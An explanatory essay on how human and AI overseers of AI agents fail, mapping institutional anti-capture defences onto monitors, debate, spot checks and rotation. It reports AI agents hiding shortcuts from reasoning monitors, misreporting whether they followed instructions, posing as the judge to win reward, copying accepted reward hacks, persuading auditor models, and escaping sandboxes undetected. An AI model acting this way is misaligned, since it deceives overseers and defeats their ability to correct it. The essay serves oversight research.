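An AI system may not need to persuade its overseer of anything if the overseer has stopped paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails.

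Their paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. The best-established findings are that people often accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, and that they agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own. These findings come from many kinds of automation and mostly from studies of users. The research closest to oversight was on experienced programmers who supervise coding agents. The programmers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of the other evidence is weaker. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is little evidence of whether they could spot an agent's mistakes.

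Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop in training but don't measure it. If developers count an overseer's approval as a sign of success, a tired overseer who approves anything fluent will feed bad data into the next round of training. The agent might then learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which would make overseers even less careful. The GPT-4o update shows that training on approval can go wrong in a similar way, but the approval there came from ordinary users. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for the loop by checking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer gets tired.

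One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow a long plan while the agent carries it out. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, regular AI users seemed to cope better with flattery, which gives the objection some support, but choosing an investment with a chatbot's help is a much easier task than overseeing an agent. Passivity is also hard to measure directly. If an overseer objects less often each month, the overseer may be losing concentration, or the agent may be making fewer mistakes.

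### An auditor that hears a reply

AI models that monitor other models may be open to persuasion by them. The essay *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes 150 invented cases about purchasing, requests for special access to systems, and the disclosures that accompany a new AI model. In each case, a model called the actor had made a decision supported by some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the written policy. A second model, the auditor, gave a private first verdict. In most versions the actor could then reply before the auditor gave its final verdict.

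When the actor couldn't reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the actor could reply, the auditor dropped its objection and approved the decision in 12 percent of cases, although the actor had supplied no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a confident or polished explanation in place of evidence reduced this to 4 percent.

One case concerned an AI model that had passed its overall test but performed poorly for small businesses. The auditor noticed the gap at once. The actor admitted that the evidence was incomplete, but argued that it would be reasonable to certify the model, disclose the weakness and leave the rest to later testing. The auditor then approved the certification. Beim's report on the New York Fed also described supervisors who failed to follow up on problems, but their deference had years to develop. The auditor changed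 its verdict after one reply from the actor, a model that could not offer it friendship or a job.

This is direct evidence about overseers, though the overseers were models and the test was small. If the auditor's real error rate without a reply were 12 percent, it would still judge 25 cases without a mistake about 4 percent of the time. The reminder's measured effect is a difference of only a few cases. Some of the failures are also debatable, because the test counted approval with caveats as a failure and because, as the essay acknowledges, a sound argument can justify a new verdict without adding any facts. The failures that remained after the reminder all involved disclosures about AI models, and were most common when the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and so knew exactly which doubt to address.

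### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

An overseer can also make a problem harder to see by punishing the model for mentioning it. During training, models sometimes earn a high score by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Models often mention these shortcuts in their written reasoning, where a monitor can find them. In one small Google training run, which did not contribute to any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

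According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning during training, but features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

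If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 80 of them, down from about 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported an improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

In a similar run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. Chinese officials in 1959 stopped reporting shortages because they had seen what happened to Peng Dehuai. The model's silence didn't require fear, since training made the penalised words less likely. The result comes from one small run, but it concerns the model's reasoning, which real overseers use as evidence and which the overseers'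 own scoring had made less reliable.

Models also misreport their work without any such penalty. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told AI agents to open a set of files one at a time. A typical agent agreed, then processed all fifty with a single command. Under ordinary conditions, the six models followed the instruction in none of 60 sessions. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now well out of date.

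Shin then asked nine people to judge from the text alone whether an agent had followed its instructions. They recognised none of the 15 sessions in which it had. Too much trust alone doesn't explain these errors, because a trusting reader would have judged those sessions correctly. Shin argues that no reader could ever detect the difference from text, but the mathematical result behind this claim shows only that readers can't learn more than the text contains, which in some tasks might be a lot. Here the text contained little evidence, but the log of the agent's commands, which the agent did not write, recorded whether it had opened the files one by one.

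## Defences against capture that have a counterpart in AI oversight

The command log in Shin's experiment was useful because the agent played no part in writing it. The human defences that worked also gave the principal information the agent did not control, such as a second reading from the same chimney or a sealed letter from another official. Each defence has a rough counterpart in AI oversight. Researchers have tested some of these counterparts, mostly on tasks with known answers, and have only proposed others.

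| Human defence | Counterpart in AI oversight | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Independent advisers | A checking model from another developer, or a human expert with separate data | Several experiments on checking models; mainly theory on experts |
| Adversarial review | Models that debate or criticise an answer in front of a judge | Experiments with human and AI judges, and in training |
| Separate payment | A checker that the system's own team does not train or choose | Proposals, and one training experiment that bears on them |
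| Hidden preferences | Keeping the evaluator's opinion out of the question | Experiments, mostly on older models |
| Random re-measurement | Unmarked tasks with known answers | Experiments that measure errors but not deterrence |
| Rotation | Changing the monitoring models and human reviewers | Proposals |

### Checkers from another developer

The Yongzheng emperor could compare his officials' reports because they wrote separately and had their own sources. The simplest counterpart in AI oversight is to have one developer's model produce an answer and another developer's model check that answer without seeing the conversation that led to it.

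Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared checkers across 37 models and nine sets of problems, from sudoku to factual questions. They measured a checker's value as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

If a model gets 60 percent of problems right, for example, and 75 percent of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain from checking is 15 points. Models gained most from a checker in a different model family and least from checking their own work. Two families can come from the same developer, so this is only indirect evidence about developers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias in questions about medical images. Every checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced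 that answer itself, even though the researchers hid where the answers came from.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model raised this to 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the outside model may have helped because it was better rather than because it was different. A cheaper outside model had no advantage over the original. Song could not verify some records of the same-model reviews.

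A model can usefully check another copy of itself if the checker has different information. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a second copy can compare several attempts at a task, focus on one doubtful claim, and look up a source the first copy never consulted.

A human expert with separate data can do the same. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for a person who repeatedly checks one model's claims. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Suppose a false claim has a 30 percent chance of surviving each check, after accounting for the person's mistakes. If the checks are independent, it has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving four (0.3⁴). Independence is hard to get from AI checkers alone, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that three leading models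 from different providers made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

### Debate and critique

The closest AI counterpart to George's multiple advocacy is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers to a question before a weaker judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge can settle questions too difficult to judge alone. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

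In early experiments, short debates did not help judges. In later experiments, debates helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They chose obscure scientific and technological topics and arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about theirs. In the main experiment, each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate with three short turns per side, and picked again. The share who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Under consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

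This is the best recent evidence that debate helps people, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent they would get by guessing. The consultancy group also started out more accurate, so it had fewer mistakes to correct. Combining judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing.

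The results for AI judges conflict. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop may be due to chance. In most other settings, debate made no clear difference. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), was more favourable to AI judges. After a debate, models instructed to imitate particular kinds of people were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges.

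Debaters can also win by style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that devices such as jargon and padding moved the verdicts of 369 people 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

Standard debate resembles devil's advocacy, because one model has to defend the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let a critic decide whether to agree with another model's answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by making the judge approve fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other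 two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. The method also requires fairly little effort, because a single critique provided almost all of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

### Rewarding the checker separately

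The AI counterpart of Gujarat's audit reform would stop the team that builds a system from training or choosing its checker.

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) suggest AI versions of five kinds of measure that people use against collusion, such as penalties, audits and rewards for informers. They argue that a team that trains agents to perform well should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that outside auditors should review the whole system. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, includes a similar separation of roles among seven principles for organising groups of AI agents. Neither paper reports an experiment on this separation.

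Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind came closer to testing the underlying idea in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker, fixed model judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. More than halfway through training, almost all of its answers contained comments in which it posed as the judge or another participant. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap.

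The critic was the same model as the solver, so it was hardly an independent adviser, but it received a higher reward when the solver received a lower one. This reward outweighed instructions, since a critic told to confirm correct solutions still learned to attack them. In preliminary tests, outside critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than having no critic. It is unclear whether they failed because they had no reward tied to the result or because they couldn't keep up with the solver.

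A reward for finding fault is still different from a reward for being right. The critic's reward depended on the judge's opinion, whereas Gujarat's bonus depended on a second measurement. Because the judge favoured length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections when it had no word limit, and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, but the critic learned only slowly.

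*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes giving American government agencies a legal reason to audit their AI tools. Courts would check whether an agency had audited its tools against set standards and, if it had, defer to it for that reason instead of for its expertise. But an agency that could choose a lenient auditor would be in much the same position as a Gujarat factory before the reform.

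### Keeping the evaluator's opinion out of the question

Han Fei told rulers to hide their likes and dislikes, but courtiers had years to work them out. An evaluator can question a fresh copy of a model that has never seen the evaluator's opinion. Telling a model to disregard an opinion it has already seen is much less reliable.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) first showed this with race and gender. They asked two older models for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without those details. The table shows the average shift, in log-odds, from the answers the same model gave without the details. Zero means no change.

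| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some of the bias for or against particular groups, but they moved the answers further from the model's blind answers. Showing the model the answer a blind copy of itself had given worked much better, and also greatly reduced sycophancy when the information hidden from the copy was the user's opinion. The model sometimes overrode that answer in the user's favour, but an evaluator who has both answers can see when this happens.

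An evaluator can use the same method to test for sycophancy on questions with no objectively right answer. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) describes asking for advice neutrally, then asking again while stating a preference for the opposite of the model's answer, with no new argument. If the model usually gives the same answer to the neutral question but reverses it when the preference is stated, the preference is the likely cause.

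To word a question neutrally, an evaluator needs to control its tone as well as leave out their own opinion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models and found that they agreed more when the user sounded unsure. Some resisted an obvious request for agreement, such as "right?", but accepted the same opinion when the user stated it plainly.

Carro and colleagues also hid the judges' starting beliefs from the debaters. They did not test debaters who knew those beliefs, so the effect of hiding them is unknown.

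### Spot checks with known answers

Gujarat's auditors didn't know which of their readings a second team would repeat. An AI developer can similarly mix unmarked tasks with known answers into ordinary work and score both the agent and its monitor on them. Song planted errors in a test of this kind, and even the mixed pair of reviewers missed 43 percent of them.

Overseers also need known answers to interpret an AI judge's approval. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepted a wrong answer when it had made the same mistake. The study advises calibrating each judge separately for each model it assesses.

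Suppose, with invented numbers, that spot checks show a judge approving 90 percent of a model's correct answers and 40 percent of its wrong ones. If the judge approves 65 percent of all the model's answers, the share x that is really correct satisfies

0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.65,

so x is 50 percent. If the judge approves only 20 percent of another model's wrong answers, the same approval rate means that about 64 percent of that model's answers are correct. Without the spot checks, the two models would look equally good.

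Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits as well as audits prompted by an alarm, because agents might learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The AI studies here measure errors against known answers, but do not test whether agents behave differently when they expect a check.

### Changing the monitors

The record of term limits suggests that rotating overseers works best when the agent's influence takes time to build and the next overseer doesn't depend on the agent for information.

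A monitoring model may not form friendships with the system it monitors, but a system trained against it for long enough can learn its weaknesses. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the fixed judge became less reliable as training without a critic continued. This supports part of the case for rotating monitors, but the researchers didn't test whether replacing the judge would have helped.

Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating the monitoring models, updating the agents and changing which agents work together. They cite simulations in which more varied groups of AI agents colluded less, which supports using varied agents but doesn't show that replacing them over time helps. Replacing monitors may be less disruptive than replacing legislators, because a new model can receive its predecessor's records at once. Rotating human reviewers is harder. It could give tired reviewers a rest, but their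 replacements might need the agent to explain its own work.

### When a reviewer may overrule the agent

A reviewing model with the power to overrule an agent can overturn good decisions as well as bad ones, like the officials who can overrule auditors under India's new rules.

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) compared two rules for when a reviewing model can overrule an agent. The agent had to choose whichever of seven options did the most good while meeting a fixed requirement, such as a budget limit. The reviewer assessed the agent's proposal and could recommend another option. Under "broad override", its recommendation always became the decision. Under an "evidence gate", the recommendation became the decision only if the reviewer supplied figures showing that the proposal broke the requirement and the replacement met it, and a program confirmed those figures. Ali applied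 both rules to the same reviews, so only the reviewer's authority differed.

The table shows how many percentage points the gate added to the share of decisions that were the best available, compared with broad override.

| Task and reviewing model | Proposal was already best | Proposal broke the requirement | Proposal was allowed but not best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0 | −2.1 |
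| Policies, Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Public projects, Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Public projects, Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0 | −87.5 |

On the policy tasks, each reviewer with broad authority replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. The gate prevented this, but it also blocked improvements to proposals that already met the requirement, which were common on the public projects.

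Which rule is better therefore depends on how good the agent is. Among proposals that meet the requirement, let c be the share that are already best, G the gate's gain on those, and L its loss on the rest. The gate does better when

c > L / (G + L).

For the public projects, c must exceed 46 percent with Qwen as the reviewer and 68 percent with Mistral. For the policies, 2 percent is enough with Qwen and 7 percent with Mistral.

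Ali also tried telling the reviewers explicitly that they could keep a proposal. Qwen then kept all 48 proposals that met the requirement, but also 19 of the 48 that broke it. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse options. Both are small models, and a program could easily check every figure. An evidence gate is better suited to enforcing a budget limit than to judging whether a research plan is wise, and it does not protect anything the requirement leaves out.

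Groups of reviewers need rules too. Törnberg proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, having them record their judgments before seeing each other's, and allowing independent appeals. Results from Carro and colleagues partly support this. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent, but discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels drawn from different models from 58 to 64 percent. Törnberg wants to compare matched groups of AI agents under different rules, and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that applies some of these principles.

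Idowu and colleagues also propose rewarding the first agent to report collusion, as competition authorities do with companies that confess to price-fixing. This bears on the dispute over whether the sycophants in Cotra's story would report schemers. As evidence, they cite a theoretical scheme for pricing software and simulations in which pricing agents colluded less as penalties rose. They warn that agents could file false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward.

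## Where the defences fail when the agent is an AI system

Economists have spent decades studying agents who know more than their principals, and Robin Hanson thinks the results should make people less worried about capable AI systems. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who must hire people to run the kingdom. He suspects the child would be better off with abler agents to choose from, and argues that it is far from obvious the child would be worse off.

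Hanson was answering the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want. In that future, for example, investors who hope to do good are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have. Some systems also seek influence for its own sake, and people eventually lose control.

Hanson's objection concerns agency rents, the extra income agents earn because the principal can't see everything they know and do. He expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so people who get twice as much done would lose about twice as much to rents. Economic models usually assume agents are perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, yet the rents in these models are typically modest. The conditions Hanson lists as making agents harder to control include hidden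 actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate, but not intelligence.

Christiano told Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson that the scenario doesn't require enormous rents. As they report his position, AI systems earn ordinary rents, and the main harm comes later, when those rents have given them more influence over the future than people have. In an invented example, AI systems produce 100 units of wealth a year and keep 10. If people spend 85 of their 90 and the AI systems save all 10, the AI systems will own two-thirds of all new savings (10 out of 15), even though people grow richer every year. Economic models of agency measure the rents but not what the agents do with them afterwards.

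Carlier and Davidson also doubt that these models tell us much about agents far cleverer than their principals. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models assume that courts will enforce whatever contract the principal writes, and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. An AI system might find a harmful action that its overseers had never considered. Carlier and Davidson are less concerned about the enforcement assumption, since they expect people to stop using AI systems they can't hold to an agreement.

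The courtroom model partly supports Hanson, since even the cleverest prosecutor can't leave the judge worse off than with no evidence unless the judge misunderstands the investigation. Egorov and Sonin's model is an exception to Hanson's claim, because a more competent vizier is better at judging when he can safely betray the ruler. Abler agents therefore look fairly safe if the principal understands how they select evidence and can hold them to their terms. The risk from abler AI systems depends largely on which of these conditions they meet.

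### Advisers that make the same mistakes

AI models learn from much the same text by similar methods, which makes it harder to find independent advisers among them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. (Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions.) Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

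When models acted as judges, they also favoured models that resembled them. This was true of all nine judges in the study, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51 percent to 41. The study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and couldn't establish that similarity caused the bias.

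Other measurements support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap does to a panel. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

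k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges like them could never raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

People err together too, but apparently less. Kohli estimated that ten human raters were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This may understate how much people err together, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human raters had chosen, so a mistake most people made would not count as one.

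Choosing a checker from a different model family may help less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Using one way of reading the models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If each of two checkers accepts 20 percent of false claims, the lower correlation would reduce the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Halving each checker's error rate while keeping the higher correlation would reduce it to 4.2 percent. The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller, about one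 percentage point with one method and nothing with another.

Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models gained most when the checker came from another model family. But their models checked each other's answers, whereas Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same fixed claims.

More capable models make fewer mistakes, so they may share fewer in total even if their mistakes become more correlated. But other models will then miss a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, adds that no method of choosing among answers can help when every model is wrong. On open-ended questions, estimates based on pairs of models understated how often every model was wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

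### Cheating that spreads

AI agents can police one another only if the honest ones stay honest after they see others cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested this with programming problems that each contained a faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

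Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' work. The table shows how often agents running that model cheated in several separate experiments, depending on what they saw.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
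| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw its decisions went on to cheat. Adversarial review can therefore catch a cheat but leave it visible to other agents, which then copy it. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat serves as permission, and that any visible cheat also shows agents a method that works. The "sputnik" harvests of 1958 gave Chinese officials both permission and a method. The results also weaken the case for rewarding informers, because a warning helped much less once the system had accepted the cheat.

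This weakness doesn't always grow with capability. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models to cheat and then showed their code to other models. After ten examples from one of these sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85 percent of the time, the newer Claude Opus 5 did so 17 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 less than 1 percent. Differences in training may explain much of this, in which case developers could reduce the problem. But in some chains, the code gained more persuasive justifications as it passed between agents, which would make it harder to review.

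### An agent shaped by approval

Human advisers want approval too, but they bring habits and knowledge that the principal didn't give them. A model's conduct comes largely from training, which often rewards whatever wins approval. Hiding the evaluator's opinion, as Han Fei might have advised, can keep one answer from being tailored to it but can't undo what the model learned from earlier ratings. Hu and colleagues cite research by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made a model's wrong answers more convincing but didn't make the model correct more often.

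Suppose an overseer can recognise 80 of the 100 kinds of mistake that a model makes. Training penalises those 80, and the model stops making them. The overseer cannot recognise the remaining 20. The model has improved, but the overseer's checks now find nothing, so a clean result no longer shows that the model is making no mistakes.

Any check, including adversarial review, becomes weaker when its results feed back into training, because training then selects for passing the check. A developer can keep some checks out of training, but must also avoid using them to choose which finished model to release, since that choice selects for passing them too. The problem probably grows with capability, because a more capable model can find more answers that merely look right to a given overseer.

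### More work than people can review

Qing emperors let clerks summarise the palace memorials once there were too many to read, and AI agents can produce far more text. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, review capacity is unlikely to keep pace with AI output, commercial pressure favours weaker oversight, and people look less closely as they come to trust a system.

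Suppose an agent makes 2,000 decisions a day, two of them harmful, and a person has time to check 40 properly. If they choose the 40 at random, they will find a harmful decision about once every 25 days. That may be enough to estimate the agent's error rate but not to stop the harm.

Caputo notes that new copies of a model are cheap, so an AI reviewer could in theory examine every case instead of a sample. If it flagged 80 percent of the harmful decisions and 1 percent of the harmless ones, the person would have about 22 to check each day and would see most of the harmful ones. This advantage should grow as models become cheaper and better, but it depends on the reviewer not sharing the agent's blind spots.

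### Nothing to lose

Gujarat's accuracy bonus apparently worked because auditors wanted money. A surprise check deters a person if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from cheating. It is unclear what the penalty would be for a model that owns nothing and may not remember its last task. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could stand in for wages in the economic models, but that assumes the system wants more of it. A developer can retrain a model, which may change its behaviour whether or not the model expected the change.

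Separate payment and random checks are weaker incentives for AI agents, though both can still produce better information. The audit note in Vaid's experiment gives a little evidence that telling agents about a penalty affects them. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, but the note also told agents that the acceptance no longer stood, which alone might explain the drop.

Reputation is also less useful when the agent can change overnight. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 behaved so differently in Hu and colleagues' test that the record of one would have been a poor guide to the other's behaviour.

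An AI system's lack of a career also has a benefit. Unlike Hubert Humphrey under Johnson, a fresh copy of a model has no place in the inner circle to protect, although its training may already have taught it to agree.

### Overseers who learned from the agent

Rotation depends on new overseers being able to learn the job from someone other than the agent. New state legislators could at least consult nonpartisan budget offices, where those still existed. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI while learning a task may never gain the basic skills they need to become experts. Experienced programmers also rely on AI too much when they work in an unfamiliar language.

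If that continued for a generation, a person giving a second opinion might just repeat what an AI system had taught them. This remains a conjecture, because the evidence so far concerns individual skills over fairly short periods. Automation could also help oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that researchers who hand over routine coding and experiments could spend more time on it. Whether they do will depend on their employers.

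### Powers that no emperor had

An overseer can copy a model, question each copy separately, erase its memory and inspect some of its internal processing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that AI systems also leave logs and other traces that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Continuous monitoring, which few employees would tolerate, is feasible for AI agents.

AI agents are easy to replace because they can be copied, and Hanson lists replaceability among the factors that make agents easier to control. Carlier and Davidson think competition among AI agents could hold down their rents. Greater capability shouldn't remove this advantage, but identical copies share blind spots and might also coordinate easily.

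**Rerunning altered cases.** A minister who is asked the same question twice will remember his first answer, but a fresh copy of a model won't. Gorbett and colleagues use this lack of memory to find errors without knowing the right answers. They ask a model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and if two models do this, they share an error.

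Corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that pairs of models shared. It can't expose the rest, because a model that rejects the true claim and accepts the false one is consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no comparison of such answers can reveal these errors without a further assumption about which claims are true. The test therefore loses power as models become more consistent, unless they also become more accurate.

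Human institutions rotate overseers partly because they can't erase an agent's memory. Vaid's results suggest that erasing an AI agent's memory can reduce cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. But agents need some memory for long projects, and Hu and colleagues found that cheating also spread through memory that agents shared. As agents take on longer tasks, erasing their memory will probably disrupt their work more.

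**Testing in secret.** This advantage is already shrinking, because models increasingly recognise staged tests. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. In Gujarat, colleges avoided this problem by rechecking auditors' real readings, so there was no staged test to recognise. Overseers of AI can likewise check a model's real work, if they have a reliable way to do so and can do it before the harm is done.

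**Reading the model from inside.** Written reasoning is the easiest part of a model's internal process to read, but models can increasingly solve problems without it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes UK AISI's latest tests, in which GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

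Monitors that see only actions are a weak substitute. The institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, and the institute tested a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

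Activations may prove more durable, since a model can't compute without them. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models both accepted 13.3 percent of false claims, and that simple classifiers reading activations reduced this to 9.1 percent. The classifiers helped because they were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. A detector trained to find the remaining shared errors could tell a false claim from a true one 82 percent of the time on familiar material, but only about 65 percent on new datasets, where chance is 50 percent. These tools are also trained on examples with known answers, which overseers will lack for the hardest questions.

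Better models could help build better monitors as well as evade them. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* describes oversight as a race in which people depend on AI assistance to keep up. They can trust that assistance only while they can still catch and correct uncooperative behaviour, so overseers who fall behind can no longer trust the assistance they need to catch up.
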